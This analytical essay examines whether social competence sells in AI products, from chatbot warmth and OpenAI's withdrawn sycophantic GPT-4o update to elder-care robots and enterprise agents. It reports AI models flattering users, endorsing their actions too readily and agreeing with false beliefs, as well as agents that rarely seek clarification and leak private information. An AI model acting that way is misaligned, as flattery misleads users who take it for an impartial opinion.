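### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that unintentionally made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by rating its responses on several signals and adjusting the model to score higher. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting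 sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version.

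The approval of those first users is weak evidence that extra flattery sells, because the update also changed the model's memory and gave it fresher data, and users may have liked those changes. Flattery may also please people in a short test but annoy them after a few days.

The withdrawal doesn't prove that the market punishes flattery either. OpenAI reports no loss of users or subscribers, and three days is hardly long enough for one to appear. The company says it watched early usage and feedback, and also worried about users' mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

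Withdrawing the update made GPT-4o less sycophantic, but it probably still endorsed users' actions too readily. Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed people's actions, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the update. On average, the models did so 49% more often than human advisers.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback. It later promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when tests on users look good. Companies easily make such promises when they are embarrassed, but the lack of any upward trend in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison is at least consistent with the changes OpenAI promised.

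### Warmth over four weeks

People who talk to a chatbot every day may come to care more about its manner than people who read a single reply. To test this, Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to make it more or less friendly. At its friendliest, the model joked, talked about its feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At its least friendly, it was cold and formal. The adjustment changed how warm the model seemed but did not improve its understanding of the user. More than 2,000 UK adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

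On 100-point scales, people rated the friendly versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but not more helpful. The engagement advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, because people came to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. A company that measures customers' reactions after one conversation will therefore overestimate how much they value warmth.

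People also liked a moderately friendly version best, halfway between the model's normal behaviour and the friendliest version, which put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less friendly than that, at about 0.3 on a scale where the best-liked version was 0.5. Friendliness had been rising towards that level, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such rise in agreement from 2024 on. The two teams used different measures, but products seem to have been getting friendlier without getting more sycophantic. Friendliness and sycophancy may be hard to separate, though, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can also make it agree with false beliefs.

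The friendly versions also made people more attached. Participants felt sadder when conversations ended and, at the end of the month, were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet their sense that the AI understood them declined over the four weeks, and faster with the friendly versions. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal and emotional matters.

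The friendly versions briefly improved people's mood, but had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing after a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was small, and a comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the group discussing emotional topics missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed.

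### Companion apps

Companion apps deliberately sell this kind of attachment. Kirk and colleagues report that services such as Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI have together gained hundreds of millions of users. That total is a poor guide to what people will pay for, because somebody who tries a free chatbot once counts as much as somebody who subscribes for years. Revenue would be a better guide, but it doesn't distinguish subscribers who enjoy the app from those who can't bear to give it up. The four-week trial suggests that the second case is fairly common.

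Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, reviews research on how people's bonds with chatbots form and end. Human names, voices, small talk and a stable character encourage people to treat a chatbot as a companion. These features can also keep customers, whether or not the company adds them for that purpose. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users reacted with grief and a sense of betrayal. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service. Others felt that their companion belonged to the app, and mourned it as they would a death.

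People in the second group are very hard for a competitor to win over, because a rival may offer a wiser or cheaper companion but can't offer the same one. This market looked promising because subscribers are free to leave, but a subscriber who has grown attached probably won't, so the company has less reason to treat her well. In the economic model, *k* falls as the bond grows.

The average results may also hide serious harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population under careful supervision, and they cite lawsuits over the deaths of young users as a sign that vulnerable people face risks their trial could not measure.

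### The protest over GPT-4o

Some users treated ChatGPT as a companion app, although it isn't one. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. A protest spread under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work; some did both. Many users also objected to OpenAI making the decision for them. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and an English-speaking user who complained that the new version reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

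*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts a much larger set of posts, about 57,000, by theme. Users' experiences with GPT-4o made up 15% of them, and complaints about OpenAI's response and trustworthiness made up slightly more. Users were therefore protesting broken expectations as well as the loss of the model's warmth. A business that had built its work around one model would have had reason to complain even if nobody there thought of the model as a friend.

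The protest is weak evidence of how many people felt this way. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts on X, whereas ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-5.2 on all three measures. Three minutes on an investment decision is very different from months of daily conversation, so the protesters may have lost something that the experiment could not detect. But the typical user doesn't seem to have shared their view.

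OpenAI's later decisions support the same conclusion. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the company announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o that February, although Conlon and Schwardmann could still reach a version of it through OpenAI's service for developers in March. OpenAI had brought the model back within days, then retired it about six months later, presumably because it wanted to calm the people who wanted the model but didn't think they were worth serving indefinitely. The cost of running an old model, or worry about users' attachment to it, may also have influenced the decision.

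Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical assessment of several generations of OpenAI's models, found that their empathy had not changed. If that is right, the newer models were no worse at recognising users' feelings, and users were missing a familiar manner.

After the April update, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour, and by the end of 2025 major providers were letting users choose between friendly and businesslike personalities. This is a cheaper way to deal with differences in taste, and it eases the problem Spence described, in which a company that sells one version to everybody tailors it to the customers closest to leaving. But it may do some harm. In the four-week trial, the friendly versions moved people's view of the AI about 14 points along a 100-point scale from tool to friend, and a user who picks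 a cheerful tone from a menu is unlikely to expect that. The menu also doesn't let users choose how honest the chatbot will be, only its manner.

### Empathy that users do not notice

Real understanding is harder to sell than a friendly manner, because people may not recognise it. In the exercise-coaching study, participants often rated the least empathetic chatbot as more engaging and useful. Before the study began, more of the 106 people who filled in the first questionnaire wanted a direct coach than an empathetic one.

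The evidence that empathy helped them anyway is suggestive at best. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* started with 33 people, who were to use all three versions in turn over six weeks. The researchers could analyse only 13 of them, mainly because others dropped out. Compared with the version that showed little empathy, the clinical version increased people's intention to follow its advice, and their confidence that they could, by an extra 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, which would add up to a little under half a point over six weeks. Average step counts, intentions and confidence did not differ significantly between the versions. People reported slightly less relief from stress with the clinical version, though that result was also uncertain.

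*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on how people respond to supportive messages from AI. When people don't know who wrote a message, they tend to judge AI's messages more empathetic than the average person's. Once they learn that a message came from AI, most feel less heard and less supported. People apparently value sympathy partly because somebody took the trouble to offer it, and better software can't provide that personal effort.

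Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they showed people identical replies to requests for advice and attributed them either to a person or to an AI. People who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to return. But the label made no difference to how far a flattering reply swayed people's judgment.

An AI coach can use social understanding to help one person comfort another, so nobody has to accept sympathy labelled as a machine's. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise comforting an AI that played someone in trouble. Many felt sympathy but expressed it badly. After personal feedback from an AI coach, 22% improved by more than chance variation would explain, compared with 3% of those who got no feedback.

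### Understanding, warmth or agreement

None of these experiments asked people to pay for a chatbot, so ratings and choices have to substitute for purchases. The results suggest that most people choose a chatbot mainly for its usefulness. Before most decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather use a chat on that decision or save it for a later one. Participants wanted the chatbot more for complex decisions and for those with a correct answer, and less for moral ones. When they had asked for a chat, they also enjoyed it more and found it more useful.

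Understanding users therefore helps a chatbot sell when it leads to visibly better answers. A chatbot that works out what someone is really asking about her tax return will probably keep her as a customer, but one that uses the same understanding to tell her she treated her sister badly may lose her to a more agreeable rival. Moderate displays of warmth also help a chatbot sell, especially at first, and warmth keeps a minority of users long after they start to enjoy it less.

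Agreement is harder to classify, because people who keep paying for a chatbot that flatters them may believe they are paying for an impartial opinion. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and they praised its objectivity about as often as the other group praised the disapproving AI's. Users could check for impartiality by describing a quarrel again from the other person's side, but few have a reason to try.

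## Purchase records and clinical trials of elder-care robots

Unlike chatbot subscribers, older people in care homes do not choose the robots they live with. The manager who buys a robot for the home may never have to talk to it, and does not feel the loneliness it might relieve.

The machines differ widely in how much they need to understand about people. A bed sensor alerts staff when somebody gets up or falls. A lifting aid, which a care worker wears or brings to the bedside, helps move a resident into a wheelchair. Both are socially minimal. A robot pet such as PARO, which looks like a baby seal, displays warmth when someone strokes it but understands almost nothing. Talking companions come closest to social competence, since they start conversations, suggest activities and remind people to take their medicine.

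Care homes buy most of the sensors and lifting aids used in elder care. In Japan, they pay for them with income from public insurance and often a government grant. Older people and their relatives buy smart speakers and robot pets for use at home. Public programmes in the United States have begun to pay for talking companions, and research grants fund many of the experimental machines.

### What Japanese care homes buy

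In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues analysed a 2017 national survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which had a robot of any kind. Japan's health ministry (MHLW) asked care providers about their equipment again between September and November 2025 and presented the results in March 2026 in *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業*. About 35% of the providers replied. The 2025 column in the table covers 2,565 facilities where people live or stay overnight. The last two columns cover every provider in the survey that had bought the device.

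| Type of device | Had it in 2017 | Had it in 2025 | Median price per unit | Buyers who had stopped using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 14.9% | 47.2% | ¥150,000 | 1.8% |
| Bathing aid | 2.9% | 26.2% | ¥2,667,000 | 2.7% |
| Transfer (lifting) aid | 7.7% | 15.8% | ¥474,000 | 18.7% |
| Toileting aid | 0.5% | 2.2% | ¥330,000 | 12.8% |
| Communication robot or device | 2.8% | 2.9% | ¥250,000 | 18.8% |

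The share of facilities with monitoring devices has roughly tripled in eight years, while the share with communication robots has hardly changed. The comparison is imprecise because the 2025 survey includes group homes and short-stay centres as well as nursing homes, and the ministry may be using a broader definition of robots. But these differences are unlikely to account for the lack of growth in communication robots. Nearly a fifth of the facilities that bought one had stopped using it, so the share with one in use may be closer to 2.3%.

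The price of communication devices doesn't explain this. One costs about half as much as a transfer aid and a tenth as much as a bathing aid. A single sensor is cheaper still, but homes buy sensors in bulk. MHLW's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業一式* (2026), the full report on the same survey, puts the average total outlay at about ¥6.9 million for monitoring devices and ¥2.0 million for communication devices. It also gives an average running cost of ¥796,400 for each communication device, but the median is only ¥15,800, so a few extreme answers must have raised the average.

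Cost keeps some providers from buying anything. Of those with none of the main care technologies, 68% cited the purchase price and 49% the running costs. But cost does not explain why a home that can afford a ¥2.7 million bathing aid does not buy a ¥250,000 companion robot.

Care homes buy transfer aids and communication devices for different reasons. Of the homes with transfer aids, 94% wanted to reduce the strain on staff, while 83% of those with communication devices wanted better care for residents. About four in five of that 83% thought they had got it, and monitoring devices did no better on this measure. Yet 11.5% of the buyers of communication devices saw no benefit, the highest share for any type of device. (The report's text gives this share as below 10% for every type, which contradicts its own table.) The most common reason homes gave for no longer using their communication devices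 was that they had not had the expected effect.

Managers express more interest in companion devices than their purchases suggest. Of the providers without a communication device, 23% said they would like one, while 2.9% of residential facilities have one. The gap is large, although the figures are not directly comparable because the first group also included day centres and home-visit services.

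### How grants and staffing rules steer purchases

The government pays for some of these purchases, so they are not a pure measure of demand. Prefectures began to subsidise care robots in 2015. In 2017 a typical grant covered half the price of a robot, up to ¥100,000, and went to the first homes to apply. Some prefectures planned no grants, while one planned more than one subsidised robot per nursing home. Eggleston and colleagues found that homes were more likely to have a robot in prefectures that had planned more grants.

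Subsidies still influence purchases. In the 2025 survey, 40% of providers with monitoring devices said a subsidy had prompted the purchase. Among providers that had bought any care technology since the 2023 fiscal year, 69% had applied for a subsidy, and most applicants received all or part of what they asked for.

The official definition of a care robot includes communication robots, so grants alone do not explain why homes prefer sensors. Insurance payments favour sensors more directly. Since 2024, homes have been able to claim an extra payment for using technology to improve productivity. The rate is higher for homes that provide a monitoring device for every resident and a headset or similar device for every staff member. A companion robot does not help a home meet these requirements. In August 2025, 32% of the main type of nursing home claimed the lower rate and 3% the higher one. One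 facility told MHLW that it saw no need for a sensor at every bed, which suggests that the higher rate may push some homes to buy more sensors than they find useful.

Japan also lets certain care facilities operate with fewer staff if they use technology well, which could allow them to replace workers with sensors. By mid-January 2026, only 27 facilities had registered for the exemption. Among those that had not, 38% said they weren't considering the lower staffing level. Only 3% of providers with monitoring devices had reduced their night staff. Most homes already have trouble finding enough workers, and the government expects Japan to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

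The government sets the price of nursing-home care too. Homes cannot charge more for a better service, and they are nearly full, with about 97% of places occupied in long-stay homes and 90% in rehabilitation facilities. This largely rules out higher prices and more sales, the two ways to profit from quality in Spence's analysis. A home therefore earns almost nothing if a companion robot makes a resident happier, but if a lifting aid persuades a care worker with a bad back to stay, the home avoids having to replace her in a very tight labour market. In the economic model, *k* is close to zero for the resident's comfort, while savings on staff count in full. The homes are non-profit, and many managers surely care about loneliness for its own sake, but they have to pay for any measures against it out of a fixed income.

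### What the machines do for staff and residents

Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, since a home may buy robots because it can't find workers. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used prefectures' plans for robot grants. A home in a prefecture that planned many grants is more likely to buy a robot for reasons unrelated to its own staffing. If homes in those prefectures also end up with more staff, and the prefectures are otherwise alike, the robots are the likely cause.

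By this method, having a robot increased the number of care workers by 28% and of nurses by 39%. All of the increase came from part-time and contract employees. Homes with robots were also less likely to report problems retaining staff, but their revenue did not grow faster.

The staffing estimates are too large to take literally. They imply that a robot, which may be only a bed sensor, roughly doubles a home's part-time and contract care workers from an average of about 12. The simple comparison found only 3 to 8% more staff. The survey also did not record working hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would appear to have added staff. The evidence that robots did not displace staff is more convincing than the evidence that they created jobs.

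The main source on quality of care is *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), which surveyed nursing homes in 2020 and 2022. As homes adopted robots, the robots took over a larger share of particular tasks, care workers shifted their effort to what the researchers call "human touch" tasks, and staff restrained residents less often. *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a summary by the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers, which bedridden people develop when nobody turns them often enough, and 7% fewer falls at night.

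A bed sensor detects only whether someone is in bed. It can still improve the social side of care if it saves a worker from checking on ten sleeping residents and gives him time to sit with the one who is awake. A socially minimal machine may therefore do more for a lonely resident than a robot that talks to her.

The evidence for this is encouraging but not conclusive. The study shows only a correlation, although ITIF writes that quality "improved immensely". Homes that bought robots during the pandemic may have had better managers, who would have reduced pressure ulcers anyway. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Lee and colleagues also report that residents fell more often in homes with mobility robots, which help people move about, perhaps because frail people attempted more than they safely could.

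Monitoring may also reduce human contact. In the ministry's survey, 40% of providers with monitoring devices had replaced fixed night rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, and 36% had made rounds less frequent. Fewer visits mean less disturbance for residents who sleep through the night, but those who lie awake may miss the company, and a sensor that detects only movement cannot detect loneliness. Among homes that claim the productivity payment, 61% said it had reduced the strain on staff, 32% that care had improved and 19% that residents slept better.

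Managers, who buy the sensors, may also judge them more favourably than the workers who use them. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing-home managers in January 2020, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a separate government survey of workers who had used the devices, 42% said they reduced their psychological burden, though the questions in the two surveys were not identical.

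Nursing staff tend to welcome robots for heavy or indirect work but worry about robots that take over companionship and emotional support, according to research that Eggleston and colleagues review. Robots can also create work, because somebody has to fix them and help residents use them. A companion robot that needs a care worker beside it saves no labour, although one small study found that communication robots eased the night shift.

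### Whether companions reduce loneliness

Weak sales of companion robots would need no further explanation if the robots did little for lonely people. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 73 people who lived alone in or near Tokyo and felt lonely. Their average age was 82, and nearly all were women. Half received BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks, and the other half received nothing until the trial ended.

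Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group, on a scale from 20 to 80. The estimated effect was a reduction of 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.9. Wellbeing improved by 1.9 points on a 25-point scale. Neither depression nor contact with friends and family changed significantly.

The effect is real but modest. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 7-point difference, which they considered meaningful and which an earlier trial of PARO had found. Their confidence interval rules out an effect that large. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some who had a robot may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

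A more serious problem for AI vendors is that people wrote the robot's replies. Participants left voice messages, and trained operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote sympathetic answers for the robot to read aloud. Relatives could also send messages through it. Only the routine greetings, quizzes and reminders were automatic. Murayama and Takase expect the results to apply to fully automatic robots, but some participants said the conversations felt authentic because a person was behind them. This fits the earlier finding that most people feel less heard once they learn that a comforting message came from AI. The trial is good evidence that lonely people benefit from regular contact, even through a robot, but it is weak evidence that software can provide that contact.

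*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combines 19 studies of social robots, covering 1,083 older participants. It reports each result as *d*, the change in loneliness divided by its standard deviation, so a negative *d* means less loneliness.

| Studies | Number | Average *d* | 95% interval as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | −0.590 | −0.919 to −0.261 |
| With a control group | 8 | −0.878 | −1.71 to 0.042 |
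| Without a control group | 11 | −0.403 | −0.639 to −0.167 |

The second interval must contain an error. It includes zero, but the paper's *p*-value of .042 would normally mean that it doesn't. Intervals of this kind are also symmetrical around the average, as the other two are. The lower limit is 0.832 below the average, so the upper limit should be about −0.05. A missing minus sign would explain most of the discrepancy. With that correction, the result is barely statistically significant, and the true average could be anything from very large to negligible.

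The controlled studies may have found larger effects than the uncontrolled ones because of where they took place. Seven of the eight were in nursing homes, dementia centres or hospitals, where robots appeared to help more than they did in private homes. One of these seven, in which 18 Turkish hospital patients received a robotic cat, supplied four of the 20 controlled results and found a far larger effect than studies in private homes did. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest instead that rigorous methods capture the benefit better. This seems less likely, because studies without a control group usually overstate a treatment's benefit by including improvements that would have happened anyway.

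The researchers also found signs of publication bias, meaning that small studies with disappointing results may never have been published. They argue that a gap in the results is natural because a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. This explains the absence of harmful effects, but not the absence of studies in which the robot had no effect. The real average is therefore probably closer to zero than −0.59. In the Tokyo trial, which is not among the 19, the effect was a little under 0.3 standard deviations, even with people writing the replies.

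Robot pets did about as well as humanoid robots and voice assistants, with no detectable difference between the types. If that is right, a machine that displays warmth without understanding speech may comfort people as well as one that converses, and buyers have little reason to pay for understanding. But the intervals around these comparisons are very wide, and most of the talking machines in the studies were older than today's language models, which could hold a much better conversation than any of them.

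There is still little evidence on whether better conversation reduces loneliness further. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, found that earlier reviews of AI for lonely older people had conflicting results. They also found that many studies in the wider field measured usability and acceptance rather than changes in loneliness. Such studies can show a buyer which robot is easiest to use, but not which one most reduces loneliness.

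### ElliQ and Washington's Medicaid programme

ElliQ is a tabletop robot that starts conversations, reminds users about medicine and appointments, and connects them with their families. Intuition Robotics announced in *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (March 2026) that Washington State would offer it through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Eligible adults already receive care at home under one of two programmes intended to keep people out of institutions. They can ask for an ElliQ as part of their care plan.

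Neither the announcement nor the maker's page for the state's case managers gives the price Washington pays for an ElliQ, so nobody outside the programme can compare it with the cost of a few extra hours of human help.

On paper, the state is buying assistance with daily life. ElliQ's maker calls the robot an "Assistive Technology device" on its page and promises support with washing, dressing, housekeeping and similar activities, mostly through reminders. It also reports that 93% of users say the robot helps reduce loneliness. The maker evidently thinks that case managers care about loneliness, but it describes the product as a kind of help that care budgets already cover. Describing it this way can bring a companion robot to people who could never have bought one. The risk is that the state will judge the robot by how many reminders it delivers.

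The maker's figures are hard to interpret. In a pilot in two Washington counties, 95% of participants reported less loneliness, while only 43% said they felt "safer, less lonely, and less anxious" because of ElliQ's presence and its links to other people. The second question may have required all three improvements at once, but the announcement includes no explanation for the difference. It also includes no participant count or comparison group. The figures cover only current participants, so they exclude anyone who had already returned the robot. Participants used ElliQ an average of 60 times a day, which shows that they found it engaging, but the four-week chatbot trial found that people can grow attached to a warm AI without becoming less lonely.

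Independent researchers are only now collecting evidence. In *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here*, Margaret Battistelli Gardner (2026) announces a University of Texas Medical Branch study that was still recruiting in late October 2026. People aged 65 and over will keep an ElliQ at home for about eight weeks, and the researchers will study how they use it and what doesn't fit into their day. The announcement mentions no control group, so the study may show more about whether people like living with the robot than about whether it relieves loneliness. It also repeats the maker's 95% figure as proof that ElliQ works.

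Washington extended ElliQ to the whole state before anyone had published a randomised trial of it there. That may have been reasonable, since care workers are scarce and the robot seems unlikely to do much harm. The decision shows that a state will pay for ElliQ, but it is only weak evidence that older people benefit from it.

### Why companions sell poorly

Low value, high cost and an indifferent payer could each explain the weak sales. A comparison with transfer aids in Japanese care homes helps separate these explanations. Transfer aids cost nearly twice as much as communication devices, and buyers give up on them just as often. The most common reason for both is that the expected effect did not appear. The payment that favours sensors requires neither device. Yet homes are more than five times as likely to have a transfer aid as a communication device. The most obvious difference is that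 a transfer aid spares the staff, whose departure would cost the home money, while a communication device mainly benefits the resident.

This suggests that who pays is a large part of the explanation, but homes do place some value on company for residents. In the ministry's survey, 2,682 providers employed paid care assistants, and 1,170 of them had the assistants talk with residents. One facility reported that its assistants spent more time with residents than its regular staff did. Only 191 providers had ever bought a communication device. Homes will pay for conversation from a person who can also make the beds, but a robot that can only talk is poor value by comparison, even for a manager who cares a great deal about loneliness.

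Private households are a further test because the buyer often lives with the robot or loves someone who does, so a buyer's indifference cannot explain poor sales. Household sales have disappointed too. Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, went on sale in the United States in 2017 for $899, and its maker collapsed the following year. Mayfield Robotics abandoned Kuri, a small robot on wheels, in 2018, before most of its customers had received one. Both robots were expensive and did little that a cheap smart speaker could not do. They also came before modern language models, so they are a poor guide to what a more capable companion could sell for, as the popularity of companion apps suggests.

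Useful household robots are still rare. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes lifelike home helpers as mostly a "pipe dream". It follows a New Hampshire couple testing a plain wheeled robot that some compare to a coat rack. The robot asks the husband, who has dementia, whether he wants to exercise, tells him to answer yes or no, and prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. Momotaz Begum, whose university laboratory runs the project, found that older people in focus groups preferred robots that looked like pets, but she came to think that appearance doesn't matter. She considers tabletop companions too limited because a human caregiver "does way more than social companionship".

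Cost and low value therefore explain most of the failure in private homes, while in care homes the payer's priorities matter more than the price. Washington's purchase of ElliQ fairly closely fits the earlier prediction that warm language would outsell sound judgement in elder care. Japanese care homes do not fit it, because they have bought very little of either. They mostly buy machines that make staff's work easier, and whether residents get more company depends on how staff spend the time they save.

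## Spending records and benchmark tests of enterprise agents

A company pays for its own agents' misunderstandings, whereas a resident's loneliness barely affects a care home's budget. If an office agent misreads an instruction, an employee has to fix the work during paid hours. In the economic model, *k* should therefore be close to 1 for this lost time, though it may be near zero for harm to outsiders.

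### Social competence in office work

Suppose the finance manager of the shop that sold the coat tells an agent to "clear the old refunds by Friday". She may want the agent to pay them or only to close the files. A socially competent agent would ask her, or ask the colleague who handled the refunds if she is away. It would know the office's unwritten rule that nobody pays out more than $500 without telling the accountant. If it found that a dozen refunds had gone to cancelled cards, it would report this without being asked. A socially minimal agent, even one that chats in a friendly way, would close the files and mark the job as done.

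*Reading the Room* (2026) describes norms as patterns of behaviour that a group maintains by penalising people who break them. These unwritten rules vary between workplace teams and change quickly, so a model can't rely on its training and has to observe how colleagues react. However, a penalty often doesn't reveal which rule somebody broke.

Models also differ in how readily they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models simulated office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Those models date from 2025, but *AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, still found few requests for clarification when the unclear part was a constraint, such as which records the agent may open. Agents also complied less well with unclear constraints.

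*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared more than 600 workplace emails and found that those written by models were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's were more varied. Models acting as judges consistently rated the model-written emails above the human ones. A company that uses one model to grade another's messages may therefore select for the appearance of warmth.

### What companies pay for

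The best spending data come from Ramp, a US company that handles corporate cards and bills. Its index counts actual payments by more than 85,000 US businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). These businesses are all Ramp customers, so they may not be typical.

Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of these businesses' AI spending in October 2026, up from 67.7% the month before. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from September, puts the strongest models' share of tokens at 45%, down from a peak of 53% in August. The spending and token shares together imply that a token from one of these models costs nearly three times as much as one from a cheaper model, though the two shares come from different months.

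The top 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses, and spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median business. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, so the preference for the strongest models comes largely from programmers.

Elsewhere, cheaper models are becoming more common. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made standard models the company-wide default because they cost less and still perform well. Customer support's share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks support is well suited to cheap, fast models. If he is right, companies will buy the strongest models for coding and use weaker ones for customer support.

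Specialised products can also sell quickly. Kharazian (2026) reports in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that Jev, a model designed to handle specific business tasks with few tokens, gained one percentage point of market adoption within a month of its release.

Many companies route easy work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food-delivery company, gives "lower-level work" in programming to Kimi, a Chinese model, and that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by pushing more employees towards Chinese models. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

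Routing saves money only if the router can identify which tasks are easy. An instruction to "clear the old refunds" looks like routine filing, so a router could send it to the model least likely to notice that it is ambiguous.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

Kimi and DeepSeek are open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into why American companies use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China concluded that the models are inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. They based this partly on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

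Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on infrastructure in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, defining substantial use as at least $5,000 in computing costs. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace.

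Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so payment records can miss much of this use. Ramp found open models at only 6.4% of businesses that buy AI. It counted payments to routing platforms, which overstates use because these platforms also sell closed models. However, it would miss a company that downloads a model for free.

Menlo Ventures' survey *2026* (2026) suggests wider use of open models. The venture capital firm has a stake in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to emphasise demand for closed models. According to a Chinese news report on the survey by 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, open models processed 19% of US companies' tokens in September 2026 but accounted for only 4% of their spending on models. Average prices were $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, which would produce almost exactly that split.

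The chairmen's main concern is security. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later spent $5 billion on removing it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a security analyst, as saying that companies "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". That seems too strong for Airbnb, which at least keeps the model on American infrastructure. The chairmen also want to build up American open models, so they have a reason to present dependence on China as alarming.

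In this setting, a cheap model can still be socially competent. Airbnb can train an open model on its own support cases, and a model trained on thousands of disputes between guests and hosts may handle the next one better than a stronger model without that training. The sales assistant Javo beat GPT-5.2 in much the same way. However, the figure of 80,000 exchanges a day doesn't show how many guests got what they needed.

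### Narrow agents or general ones

Companies have good reasons to buy narrow agents even when they can afford general ones. An agent that can only match invoices to orders behaves predictably, and an auditor can list everything it can do. An attacker who tricks it gains little. Narrow agents also make privacy easier to protect, because an agent with no access to personnel files can't mention one employee's illness to another. *CI-Work* (2026) tested whether office agents respect privacy norms and found that leading models do so unreliably, and that the problem gets worse when agents retrieve a lot of material. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are also worth too little to justify the price of the strongest model.

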